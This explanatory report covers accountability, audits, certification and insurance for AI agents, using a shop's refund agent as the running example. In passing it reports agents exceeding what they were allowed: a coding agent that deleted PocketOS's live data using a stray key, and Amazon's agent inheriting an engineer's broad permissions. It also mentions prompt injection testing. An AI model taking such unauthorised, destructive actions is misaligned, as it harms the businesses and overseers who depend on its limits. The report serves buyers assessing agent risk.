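Researchers have studied this problem since before agents became common. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes an "accountability horizon", the point in the chain beyond which a company can no longer see who is involved or what they do. For the shop, that horizon may lie just behind the vendor. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, points out that most proposed regulations assume some company has enough power over the system to answer for it, but often no single company does.

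The people who build the parts may not feel responsible either. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers, who often thought the questions in responsible AI guidelines were outside their power, ability or job. Part of the reason is modularity, the practice of building software from standard parts so that nobody has to understand all of them. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, an engineer who knows only how to use a part can't easily find out about bias in its data or misuse by its eventual users, so it's harder to feel responsible for them.

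The interviews predate today's agents and can't show how common this attitude is. But they suggest a risk in the frameworks, which also divide a system into parts with separate owners. An engineer who owns "input validation" might feel even less responsible for a bad refund than one with no assigned part. The Agent Owner role helps counter this risk because it requires at least one party to care about the overall result.

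Naming a company as responsible doesn't settle who inside it is responsible. The nine categories in *No One to Blame* (2026), a review of how accountability for AI fails, separate diluted responsibility within an organisation from gaps between organisations. In the Amazon outage, for example, it was unclear which employee the company meant by "user error".

Poor records make all of this worse. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which few companies keep good enough records to trace a failure and each can plausibly blame another. Identifying the organisations in the chain also takes work. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used software to extract relationships from more than 13,000 public documents and found about 9,700 organisations. Many held several roles at once, as Amazon does when it hosts one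 company's agent and sells its own. Public documents leave out private deals, however, so a shop couldn't rely on such a map to find out which companies its vendor depends on.

### Calculating shares of responsibility from records

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose a more ambitious remedy. By provenance they mean a record, kept while the agent works, of which component did what and which company supplied it. From this they would calculate each party's contribution to a harm:

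**contribution = chance of the harm as things happened − chance of the harm without that party's relevant decisions**

A party is responsible in proportion to its contribution to the harm, but only if it could reasonably have foreseen that harm. The standard is what a well-informed company in its position should have expected, so a vendor can't avoid responsibility by neglecting to test. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions, such as regulators or certifiers, that could have closed the gap but didn't.

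In an invented calculation for the $900 of wrong refunds, the loss had a 90% chance of happening as things stood. If the shop had kept its approval rule, the chance would have been 10%, so the shop's contribution is the difference, 0.8. A built-in check by the vendor would have cut the chance to 50%, for a contribution of 0.4, and a more careful model from Anthropic would have cut it to 70%, for 0.2. These add up to 1.4 because several changes could each have prevented the same loss. If no responsibility is left for institutions, the shares are 57% for the shop, 29% for the vendor and 14% for Anthropic. If Anthropic couldn't have foreseen the loss, the shop has two thirds and the vendor one third.

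The calculation makes the argument clearer, but it has two serious gaps. It fixes the ratio between the shop and the vendor but not the share that goes to institutions. The shop and vendor could bear 67% and 33%, or 6.7% and 3.3% with the other 90% left to regulators, and both splits would satisfy the definitions. The calculation also fails when two faults are each enough to cause the harm. Suppose the vendor's instructions tell the agent to refund every complaint, and the shop separately adds a policy of never questioning a customer. The harm would still occur if either fault were removed, so both contributions are zero and neither company counts as responsible.

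The experiments support a smaller claim. Hu and colleagues trained monitors to predict from the first part of an agent's run whether it would fail, and the monitors did far better than chance on four sets of tasks. On a web-browsing test, for example, one pattern of off-target searches signalled a 51% risk of failure about a quarter of the way through. Such a warning could be very useful for stopping an agent in time. But Hu and colleagues then attribute the pattern to a tool developer's failure to set limits on searching, which the monitor didn't measure. A pattern can predict failure without causing it, just as emails in capital letters might predict bad refunds without causing any. Hu and colleagues accept that contribution can't be observed directly, and that people must still judge what each party should have foreseen.

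The records would also be difficult to collect because, in the refund example, they are spread across several companies. Hu and colleagues acknowledge the objection that such record-keeping favours large companies, but reply that lack of trust limits the use of agents more than cost does. That may be true for a bank, but it is doubtful for the mug shop in the example. The shop could get much of the benefit from a simpler log that records the model version, the vendor's instructions, the key's permissions and the approval rule in force for every refund. This wouldn't be enough to calculate each party's percentage of the responsibility, but it would show that somebody had deleted the approval rule before the $900 went out.

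## The Delve allegations: how far a SOC 2 report can be relied on

A shop can log its own settings, but it can't see whether the vendor's engineers share passwords or change the agent's code without review. To check, buyers usually ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant tests the vendor's controls. In March 2026 an anonymous author accused Delve, a startup that helps companies obtain these reports, of producing hundreds of near-identical ones. Delve denies the accusation, and nobody has proved it. But even an accurate report would leave out most of what the shop wants to know about how its refund agent behaves.

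### How an examination works

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, sets the standards, and only a licensed accountant may sign a report. In Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, the AICPA's Amy Pawlicki stresses that the report is an accountant's opinion, not a certification. The opinion gives the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. Vendors still call themselves "SOC 2 certified", which wrongly suggests that they all passed the same test.

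The tests differ because each vendor chooses what the examination covers. The AICPA's trust services criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (whether a system does its work completely and accurately). An examination can cover any combination of them. The vendor's managers write a description of the system and list the controls they believe meet the criteria. The accountant then checks whether the description is fair and the controls are suitable.

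In a Type 1 report, the accountant judges the design of the controls on a single date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. Type 2 is much stronger evidence, because a company can write a good policy just before a Type 1 examination and then ignore it.

The accountant usually tests a sample. Suppose the vendor requires a second engineer to approve every change to the agent, and made 500 changes last year. The accountant might pick 25 and look for a record of approval. The accountant lists each missing approval in the report as an "exception". If 25 of the 500 changes had no approval, the sample would miss all of them about 27% of the time. A result of "no exceptions" therefore means failures were probably uncommon, but there may have been some.

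A SOC 2 report can receive a clean ("unqualified") opinion despite a few exceptions. The accountant gives a clean opinion if the controls met the criteria on the whole, a qualified one if some part fell short, and an adverse one if the problems were widespread. An accountant who can't get enough evidence may decline to give an opinion. A buyer who reads only the opinion can miss exceptions listed 60 pages later.

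Some important controls aren't tested. A vendor can exclude its subcontractors, and then the accountant doesn't test what they do. The vendor also lists controls that it leaves to the customer, such as closing the accounts of former staff. If the customer neglects these, the vendor's own controls may not work as described.

### A clean report on the refund agent

Suppose the refund agent's vendor hands the shop a clean Type 2 report that covers security from January to June 2026.

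| What the shop wants to know | What the report would establish |
|---|---|
| Can the vendor's former employees still read customers' emails? | Probably not, if the accountant tested how the vendor removes access |
| Does anyone review changes to the agent's instructions? | Usually, if the vendor's change controls cover instructions as well as code |
| Does AWS protect the prompts it handles? | Nothing directly, if the vendor excluded AWS |
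| How often does Claude believe a false claim about a broken mug? | Nothing |
| Does the shop's Stripe key allow too much? | Nothing, because the shop sets the key's permissions |
| Do the vendor's controls still work in December? | Nothing after June |

The testing would almost certainly not cover the model developer. The vendor rents Claude through AWS, so AWS is a subcontractor that the vendor would probably exclude. Anthropic is a step further up the supply chain and never receives the shop's data, so the vendor might not mention it. A vendor that bought the model directly from Anthropic would have more reason to list Anthropic, but could still exclude it from the testing. The shop could ask for Anthropic's SOC 2 report, but that would cover how Anthropic protects its systems, not how often Claude issues a wrong refund.

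Processing integrity comes closest to covering the agent's behaviour. If the vendor promised that its agent would follow the shop's refund policy, and included this category in the report, the accountant would have to test the controls behind the promise, such as a weekly review of 50 refunds. The accountant would confirm that the reviews took place, so the shop would know that somebody checks for wrong refunds, but not necessarily how many they find. A SOC 2 report would not normally give either of the two rates in the expected-harm formula.

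### What DeepDelver alleges

All this assumes that the accountant did the work. Delve sells software that collects the evidence for such examinations, and it promised to cut months of effort to days. It went through the startup accelerator Y Combinator and reached a valuation of $300 million. In December 2025 an anonymous email told a few hundred of its customers that their audit reports had leaked through a publicly accessible spreadsheet. A person who claims to work for one of those customers then compared information with others and published the findings under a pseudonym.

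DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleges that the company Delve wrote auditors' conclusions and that audit firms signed them without real testing. More than 99% of Delve's customers over six months supposedly used one of the same two firms. The best-known figure is that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, down to the grammatical errors, with only the customer's name and logo changed. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, repeats this figure but notes that the allegations remain unproven. Chio runs a company that sells software for managing vendor risk, so he stands to gain if buyers lose faith in SOC 2.

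Near-identical text is weaker evidence than it seems, because the criteria are the same for everyone, many startups adopt the same standard controls, and a shared template would reproduce the same typing errors in every report. Identical test results would be much harder to explain, because a medical startup and a coding startup have different systems and staff. The most serious allegation is that drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before customers had submitted any evidence. If that is true, and the auditors simply signed the drafts, the reports are worthless as evidence even for companies whose controls were fine.

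DeepDelver admits that the author's company adopted Delve's ready-made policies knowing they were inaccurate, because it didn't have time to rewrite them. Delve also supplied minutes for board meetings that, according to DeepDelver, never took place. A vendor that signs such documents misleads its own buyers, even if someone else wrote the template.

### What Delve denies and what it admits

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies that the company issues reports. It says that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and sign the final reports, and that customers can choose an auditor from Delve's network or bring their own. Delve also says that overlapping language is normal and that the board minutes are templates for customers to edit.

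The same statement confirms that customers receive a draft report before the auditors test the controls. This alone is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because the vendor's managers are supposed to write the report's description of the system. The dispute is over whether the drafts also contained conclusions that only the auditor should write.

Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, later conceded in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve was dropping audit firms that did not meet its standards, halting any automation that touched audit work, and offering customers free re-audits. Kaushik did not admit that any report was false, and called some of the claims fabricated.

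He also alleges that an attacker bought Delve's product under false pretences, copied internal data and used it in a smear campaign. He says the stolen data included an audit-tracking spreadsheet that later appeared in the anonymous post, which suggests that at least this spreadsheet is genuine. Whether a whistleblower or a thief leaked it makes little difference to what the reports contain.

Some customers didn't wait for the allegations to be proven. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Lovable and Wispr Flow were among those that announced they were moving to rival platforms. On 4 April Delve's chief operating officer, Selin Kocalar, wrote that Y Combinator and Delve had "parted ways", according to Analytics Drift's *Delve Removed from Y Combinator After Fake Compliance Scandal Rocks AI Startup*. Despite the word "Removed" in that headline, Kocalar's words don't establish who ended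 the relationship or why.

As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have announced an inquiry into Delve or any findings, and it isn't obvious which regulator would. Oliver notes in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that state boards govern individual accountants and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) steps in when public companies are affected, but it is less clear who checks the reports private companies use to win contracts. Chio mentions that at least one public company reportedly cited a Delve-based report in its SEC filings, which could give the SEC a reason to investigate.

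### Who chooses the auditor

The vendor pays the auditor whose opinion the buyer relies on. Financial audits have the same weakness, but SOC 2 examinations now often involve a third party, the software company that introduces the vendor to the auditor. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* explains how this can threaten the auditor's independence. An auditor who gets most of its clients from one software company has a reason to keep that company happy. The company may also set deadlines that leave too little time for testing, or sell the examination as part of a package and set the fee, which the auditor is supposed to decide.

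DeepDelver's account of buying from Delve suggests that the price was too low to cover the work promised. Delve allegedly first asked $15,000 for SOC 2, then offered SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test together for $6,000. At $100 an hour, the penetration test alone would have cost $20,000. DeepDelver says the customer received only an automated scan.

Accountants had complained about cheap reports before the Delve story broke. In Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (February 2026), Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman describes firms whose reports are identical except for the client's logo. Schellman competes with those firms, so it has an interest in saying this, but anyone with two reports from the same firm could check the claim.

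Hardly anyone has two SOC 2 reports to compare, because confidentiality agreements usually cover them. A small company might see only one from any given auditor. If the allegations are true, this secrecy helps explain how hundreds of copied reports could have gone unnoticed until a leak let people compare them.

The AICPA has since tried to make such comparisons routine through peer review, in which accountants inspect other firms' work. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, examinations with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests breach professional standards. Reviewers who see warning signs may now compare several reports from the same firm, often about five. If a firm copied half its reports, five chosen at random would include at least two copies about 81% of the time. Comparing reports is a good way to detect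 copying, but it wouldn't catch an auditor who tailors each report and skips the tests.

The auditor must stay independent, but others bear much of the loss if it doesn't. KPMG's *Beyond checkbox* points out that the audited company is left with a report nobody trusts. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that liability may also fall on companies that relied on flawed certifications.

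### LiteLLM: certified, then breached

LiteLLM, a Delve customer, makes an AI gateway, which is software that connects an application to models from many developers. A gateway is a valuable target because it often handles the keys to all those models. Apostol reports in *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach* that Delve had handled LiteLLM's SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certifications.

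On 24 March 2026, days after DeepDelver's post, attackers published versions of LiteLLM containing malware that stole passwords and keys. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* explains that they had hijacked the maintainers' accounts and bypassed the normal release process. Researchers noticed the malware because a bug in it crashed the computers it infected. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* reports that PyPI, the public library that distributes LiteLLM, blocked all downloads of it less than three hours after the attackers uploaded the more aggressive version.

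There is little evidence that a fake audit let the attackers in. Nobody has established that LiteLLM's reports were false, and investigators suspect that the attack began with an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner. A careful auditor might have found weaknesses in how LiteLLM protected its maintainers' accounts, or might have correctly judged the controls adequate by the standards of the time. A sound examination lowers the chance of a breach only if it leads the company to fix something, or if companies with poor security fail it.

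The malware spread through LiteLLM's free, open-source version, while TechInformed reports that the company offered its SOC 2 reports to customers on its paid enterprise plan. Whether the accountant examined the free version's release process depends on how LiteLLM described its system. An agent vendor that saw "SOC 2" on the website and downloaded the free package could have been relying on an examination that didn't cover that package.

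LiteLLM left Delve within a week. Its technology chief, Ishaan Jaffer, said it would use a rival platform, Vanta, and choose an independent auditor itself, according to Digital Today. Choosing its own auditor addresses the worry about auditors who depend on a software company for clients. LiteLLM has since completed the new examination, it announced in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*.

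### What a good Type 2 report is worth

Pawlicki says that most vendors hire credible auditors and most auditors do the work properly. The AICPA has an interest in saying so, but a law firm writing on Mondaq also suspects that the alleged practices are not the norm. The firm accepts that nobody knows how common they are.

SOC 2 reports can still be useful even if a few are bad. Suppose 80% of vendors have sound controls, and a proper examination passes 95% of those and 20% of the others. A buyer who sees a clean report can then be 95% confident that the vendor's controls are sound. If one report in ten came from an auditor who passes everybody, that confidence would fall only to 93%. But vendors with weak controls have more reason to look for such an auditor. If half of them used one, along with a tenth of the sound vendors, the buyer's confidence would fall to 86%. A buyer who knew that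 a particular report came from such an auditor could be only 44% confident, well below the 80% before seeing any report. These numbers are invented, but finding out who signed the report seems well worth the effort.

A properly conducted Type 2 report also covers the kinds of failures that have caused real damage. In Amazon's December outage, engineers reportedly skipped a second person's approval, and one had a role with broader permissions than expected. An accountant can test for both problems by comparing months of records with the company's rules. A vendor's demonstration or questionnaire answers are much less likely to reveal them, and a model's system card doesn't cover them.

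### AI in the criteria

The current trust services criteria apply to any kind of system and have no category for AI. An examination can still cover AI, because a model can affect whether a vendor keeps its promises on security or accuracy. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting* lists model reliability, bias and explainability among the risks that may need attention.

The AICPA is also revising the criteria. KPMG expects a version designed for SOC 2 and SOC 3 (a shorter report for the general public), with new or expanded considerations for AI. If the new criteria cover how vendors monitor their models' reliability, an accountant could confirm that the monitoring takes place even if the agent is unreliable. To learn how often the agent fails, the shop would still need results from tests of the agent itself. This is one reason vendors can now combine a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, a standard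 written for AI agents.

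## AIUC-1: certifying an agent by audit and adversarial tests

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 to cover what a SOC 2 report leaves out. To earn a certificate, a vendor must show its controls to an auditor and let AIUC try to make its agent misbehave. The refund shop could learn more from AIUC-1 than from a SOC 2 report or a system card, because AIUC tests the vendor's product rather than the model alone. But the public usually learns only that a product passed.

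### What the standard requires

AIUC revises the standard every quarter. The release of 15 July 2026 has 51 requirements in six domains. The numbering runs to 53 because AIUC merged two requirements into others early in 2026. AIUC included the release in its *Response to Consultation*, submitted that July to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors the world's financial system.

| Domain | Requirements | Example for the refund agent |
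|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Limit which customer records the agent can read |
| Security | 10 | Have outsiders try prompt injection at least quarterly |
| Safety | 12 | Block answers on topics outside the agent's job |
| Reliability | 4 | Cap the refunds it can issue |
| Accountability | 15 | Name the person who approves a change of model |
| Society | 2 | Guard against help with cyberattacks or weapons |

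Each requirement has core controls, which the vendor should have, and most also have supplemental controls, which it may add. Some requirements are entirely optional. According to ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds a certificate, the controls that apply also depend on what the agent can do.

AIUC's FSB submission uses an unauthorised refund as an example. The core controls restrict the agent to approved tools, limit the number or value of its transactions, and log what it does with each tool. Outside testers then try to make it break those limits. Human approval is only a supplemental control, and a way to pause or stop the agent is optional. The shop could therefore buy a certified agent that issues refunds without human approval and has no pause or stop control.

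AIUC-1 handles model changes better than the two industry frameworks, neither of which clearly calls for retesting the agent after such a change. Under AIUC-1, the vendor must name someone to approve a new model or a significant change to the agent's instructions, and must test the agent before releasing the change. However, outside testers might not examine the changed agent until the next quarterly round.

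The two Society requirements provide much weaker evidence about the agent itself. Their core controls call for test results from the model's developer, so a vendor could largely meet them with the developer's system card.

### UiPath, from scoping to certificate

AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while an audit firm checks the vendor's controls. Schellman (2026) became the first authorised auditor in February. Sensiba (2026) gained full accreditation in November, after AIUC watched it audit Cresta, which makes customer-service AI. Sensiba says the auditor reviews the code, configuration and logs of the live product.

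Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from the maker of another customer-service agent, divides the process into four steps that together take roughly four to ten weeks. The vendor first agrees on the scope, then gathers evidence of its legal policies, daily operations and technical safeguards. Next, AIUC tests the agent and the vendor fixes weaknesses. Finally, the vendor receives a report and a certificate, which lasts 12 months if the vendor keeps up the tests at least every three months.

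UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, went through this process and announced its certificate in March 2026. The scope included Agents, Autopilot and Intelligent Extraction Processing. Schellman, which had already certified UiPath under another AI standard, did the audit. UiPath (2026) reports that the testers used more than 2,000 scenarios.

A total of 2,000 scenarios is smaller than it sounds because the standard calls for six kinds of outside test, including tests of prompt injection, invented answers and misuse of tools. If AIUC spread the scenarios evenly over three products and six kinds of test, each product would face about 110 of each kind. Readers also can't learn much from the total without the results, and UiPath does not announce how many scenarios its agents failed, how serious the failures were, what it fixed or what score it needed to pass.

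The missing results matter because vendors can fix problems before they get the certificate. Allowing these fixes is a strength of the process because they protect every customer. But an agent that failed 300 scenarios and then improved gets the same certificate as one that failed none. If the retest used the same 300 scenarios, passing it might show only that the vendor had learned to block those particular attacks.

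Much of this information should exist. According to myctrl.tools, which hosts an unofficial copy of the standard, the evidence for tool testing is a report that lists the risks tested, the methods, the findings and a timetable for fixes. Fin confirms that certified companies receive their evaluation results and advises buyers to ask for the report rather than rely on the certification badge.

Even the full report would not describe how a customer has set up UiPath's products, including which of its own accounts it has connected and which permissions it has chosen. AIUC told the FSB that certificates for a provider "do not by themselves demonstrate" that a customer has properly configured and controlled a particular use.

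### How ISO/IEC 42001 differs

Schellman had already certified UiPath under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The auditor first reviews the documents and design of the company's management system, then checks how well it works in practice, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. The certificate lasts three years, with annual checks.

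A company can manage AI carefully and still sell an agent that makes too many mistakes. For example, the refund vendor might measure how often its agent accepts false claims, discuss the figure every month and decide that its customers can tolerate it. Its management system could be well run, but the shop would still lose the money. An agent could also do well in AIUC's tests even if its vendor would be slow to notice the next version getting worse.

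Many of AIUC-1's 15 accountability requirements concern governance, such as a plan for security breaches, an acceptable use policy and a record of where the vendor processes data. A vendor could meet most of these without changing how its agent behaves. UiPath's *AIUC-1 certification* therefore oversimplifies when it presents AIUC-1 as evidence of good behaviour and the other standard as evidence of good governance.

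### SOC 2 and AIUC-1 together

In October 2026 the AICPA, which sets the standards for SOC 2, announced a joint offering with AIUC. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) says it combines the SOC 2 and AIUC-1 reviews for AI agents. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

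The combination makes sense because each review covers something the other largely misses. The shop could learn from a SOC 2 examination whether the vendor's former employees lose access to customers' emails, and from the AIUC-1 tests whether text in one of those emails can hijack the agent. Fin describes an AIUC-1 certificate as a point-in-time assessment, whereas a Type 2 SOC 2 report covers several months.

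"Comprehensive" is still an overstatement, because neither review covers the permissions the shop gives its Stripe key. A buyer should also check that both reviews cover the same product. A vendor might have a SOC 2 report for its whole cloud service but an AIUC-1 certificate for only one of the five agents that run on it. A shop that bought one of the other four would have no test results for it.

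The offering also gives AIUC-1 some of the accounting profession's credibility, which could encourage buyers to rely on it before anyone knows how well it works. Vendors see value in the certificate. Bramwell (2026), in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, reports BlackLine's November announcement that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn one. With categories this narrow, many other vendors could also claim to be first.

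### The vendor's choices

The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser considers a certificate useful evidence that somebody tested an agent's controls, but has three worries about how the scheme works. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that AIUC-1 contains no definition of an AI agent. This leaves each vendor free to choose which of its products to put forward, and which tools and data the review covers. (AIUC proposed a definition of an agent to the FSB, but for the FSB's glossary.)

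The vendor also influences what is tested. The July release requires the vendor to list risks, and testers use that list to set the scope of several tests. If the refund vendor's list leaves out false claims about broken mugs, AIUC could follow the standard without ever sending the agent such a claim. A buyer should therefore read the list as well as the test results.

The vendor also chooses its auditor, as with SOC 2. Zeltser worries that competition for repeat business could make auditors less strict. Terry O'Brien of Schellman, AIUC's partner, was among the accountants who complained about cheap, careless SOC 2 reports. In the same month, AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani praised the partnership with Schellman for making certification "faster and more efficient". A fast audit can be a good one, especially if the vendor has its records ready, but buyers can't tell from the certificate whether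 it was.

AIUC also accredits the auditors itself. For ISO/IEC 42001, Schellman had to satisfy ANAB, a separate accreditation body. An AIUC-1 auditor that thought AIUC's tests were poor would have to raise this with the company that controls its accreditation.

### One company in four roles

Zeltser's most serious criticism is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. He cites Zack Korman, who argues that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the scheme to credit ratings. Rating agencies earn their fees from the businesses they assess, which is one reason why many ratings were too generous in the run-up to the 2008 crash.

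Vendors that AIUC certifies also help shape its standard. UiPath became a "founding technical contributor" before its own audit, Business Wire reported, and ElevenLabs is also a technical contributor. Companies that build agents know where agents fail, so it would be foolish to exclude them, but they also benefit if the standard requires what they already do. KPMG, which had its own agent certified, is joining a consortium of more than 250 corporate security leaders who help shape the standard. These leaders often buy agents, so they may partly balance the vendors' influence.

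AIUC's public statements are not always consistent. When the audit-software company Fieldguide earned a certificate in May 2026, Dattani said that auditors could now "confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy" (Fieldguide, 2026). AIUC's July submission to the FSB, to which Dattani contributed, is more careful and a better guide for buyers. It states that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety.

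The submission also discloses that AIUC has a commercial interest in outside assurance. It warns that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". That risk applies to AIUC too. If its tests miss a type of attack, they will probably miss it in every agent it certifies.

### Would AIUC lose money on a bad certificate?

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. This does distinguish AIUC from a credit rating agency, which could collect its fee and leave investors with the loss.

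This incentive is stronger the more of the risk AIUC keeps, and insurers often share or pass on their risks. Suppose a weak agent has a 10% chance each year of causing a $1 million insured loss. If AIUC bore the whole loss, insuring the agent would cost it $100,000 a year on average, perhaps more than it earned from the vendor. If other insurers bore 90%, AIUC's average cost would be only $10,000 a year, and approving the agent might be profitable.

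The incentive is also weaker for agents that AIUC certifies but does not insure. ElevenLabs calls itself the first voice AI company to earn the certificate "with AI Insurance", which suggests that a vendor can have the certificate without the insurance. If an uninsured vendor's agent failed, AIUC's reputation would suffer somewhat, but AIUC would not have to pay a claim.

AIUC may also care about different failures than the buyer does. Insurance policies usually leave small losses to the customer. If the refund agent wrongly gives away $40 twice a day, the shop loses about $29,000 a year, but AIUC may never receive a claim. AIUC has more reason to worry about rare disasters, such as a leak of the whole customer database.

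Claims data could show how well the incentive works. AIUC could publish how many agents it insures, for how long and for how much, along with the number and size of claims it has paid and refused. It would also need to publish how much of each loss it paid with its own money. The most useful data would show whether agents that did badly in its tests went on to cause more claims. If they did, buyers would have good reason to trust the tests, but if scores and claims were unrelated, the tests would be measuring something other than the risk of an expensive failure.

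### Affirmative cover, silent cover and exclusions

AIUC sells affirmative AI insurance, which explicitly covers AI failures. Many ordinary business policies don't mention AI but may still cover a loss that an agent causes, which is known as "silent" cover.

Suppose the refund agent sends one customer's address and order history to another. The shop has an insurance policy that covers negligent acts by its employees. The insurer could argue that the agent is not an employee, and the shop could reply that an employee was negligent in setting it up. Neither side wrote the policy with agents in mind, so the shop might not know whether it was covered until after the loss.

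An AI exclusion removes this doubt by ruling out cover. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. Insurers are still deciding how much AI risk to cover, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*. A shop that had silent cover last year could lose it at renewal, so it should check for new exclusions before it lets an agent issue refunds.

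The vendor's insurance may not help the shop either. A policy that protects the vendor against claims normally pays only if the vendor is legally responsible for the shop's loss. The shop should ask who the policy protects, which failures it covers, and how much it would pay in total if one fault hit hundreds of customers at once.

Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, expects insurance to discipline vendors faster than governance frameworks do, because a risky agent would cost more to insure. AIUC has raised $40m for this idea. Neely sums up the argument as "the premium becomes the audit", but that works only if the insurer can tell which agents are risky. Insurers normally learn this from years of claims, which they don't yet have for agents. For now, the premium must depend heavily on audits and tests, so it isn't much of an independent check on them.

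Neely also calls an uninsurable agent "undeployable". This may become true for large companies whose customers insist on insurance, but the mug shop can still run an agent without it, and many small businesses probably will.

### Do certified agents cause fewer incidents?

Nobody appears to have published evidence that agents with AIUC-1 certificates cause fewer or less serious incidents than other agents. This is unsurprising for a new standard and doesn't show that certification fails. A vendor that fixes real weaknesses during the tests has probably made its agent safer, but how much safer is unknown.

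A good record over the first year would not be enough to show that certification reduces incidents. Suppose 5% of comparable agents cause a serious incident each year. Even if certification made no difference, there would be about an 8% chance that none of 50 certified agents caused one that year. Careful vendors are also more likely to apply for a certificate, so certified agents might have fewer incidents even if the tests changed nothing. A fair comparison would need uncertified agents that do similar work with similar permissions, or records of the same agents before and after certification.

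It would also need better incident reporting. AIUC has proposed to the FSB that financial companies classify incidents and near misses in a common way, recording what failed, what harm followed and which control limited the loss. This would help capture the attempts that controls stopped, which news reports rarely cover.

Individual incidents are hard to interpret too. KPMG lists Cursor among the holders of an AIUC-1 certificate, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's live data in April 2026 was running in Cursor. The deletion counts against the certificate only if Cursor already held it and it covered the features PocketOS was using. The July release requires limits on which outside services an agent can reach, but a coding agent for PocketOS might well have had permission to reach Railway, where the company kept its data. A sandbox restricting which files and credentials the agent's code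 could reach might have kept it away from the stray key, but the release lists that as a supplemental control.

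## How a buyer can check an agent vendor directly

Even if a buyer obtains the full AIUC-1 test report, it won't cover the buyer's own settings, so the buyer has to check some things itself. Government cybersecurity agencies published two sets of advice on what to look for in 2026. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the first on 1 May with the US National Security Agency and agencies from the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued the second on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had approved. This advice is interim, and the NCSC plans to replace it with formal guidance.

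### Six controls to look for

The joint document *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) contains more than 100 recommended practices, far more than a small shop could check. Six controls seem most useful for the refund agent. The August column follows the summary in Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment*.

| Control | Joint guidance, May 2026 | NCSC advice, August 2026 | For the refund agent |
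|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | Each agent has its own keys or certificates | Each agent has an identity separate from any person's | A Stripe key that nothing else uses |
| Least privilege | The minimum access its task needs | The same | Permission to issue refunds, but not to change bank details |
| Short-lived credentials | Credentials that expire when the job is complete | Credentials that expire quickly | A stolen key soon stops working |
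| Network access | Human approval for risky outbound connections | Denied by default | Connections to the mailbox, the model and Stripe only |
| Protected logs | Agents cannot write to the logs | Tamper-proof logs | A refund record that the agent can't edit |
| Shutdown | People can interrupt a running task | People can halt agents immediately | A stop button that also stops queued refunds |

Several of these controls address failures in the earlier incidents. Amazon's coding agent inherited an engineer's permissions, which a separate identity with narrow access would have prevented. If the key in PocketOS's stray file had expired, the agent that found it could not have used it.

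The shop can't add all six controls itself. It can set the Stripe key's permissions, but only the vendor can restrict which websites the agent's computer can reach. The agencies wrote their advice on identity mainly for developers, but suggest that other organisations consult it when choosing an agent. If a product lacks a control that only the vendor can add, the shop has to either persuade the vendor to add it or buy a different product.

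Heaton (2026) explains in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* that the NCSC wants organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs before they choose any controls, and not to rely on the model's built-in safety features. The joint guidance is stricter, recommending agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A refund agent reads customers' emails and moves money, so it hardly qualifies unless tight limits keep the cost of its mistakes low. The agencies also suggest considering simpler solutions. If most of the shop's complaints concern orders under $20, ordinary software that refunds those orders on request might handle most complaints without a model.

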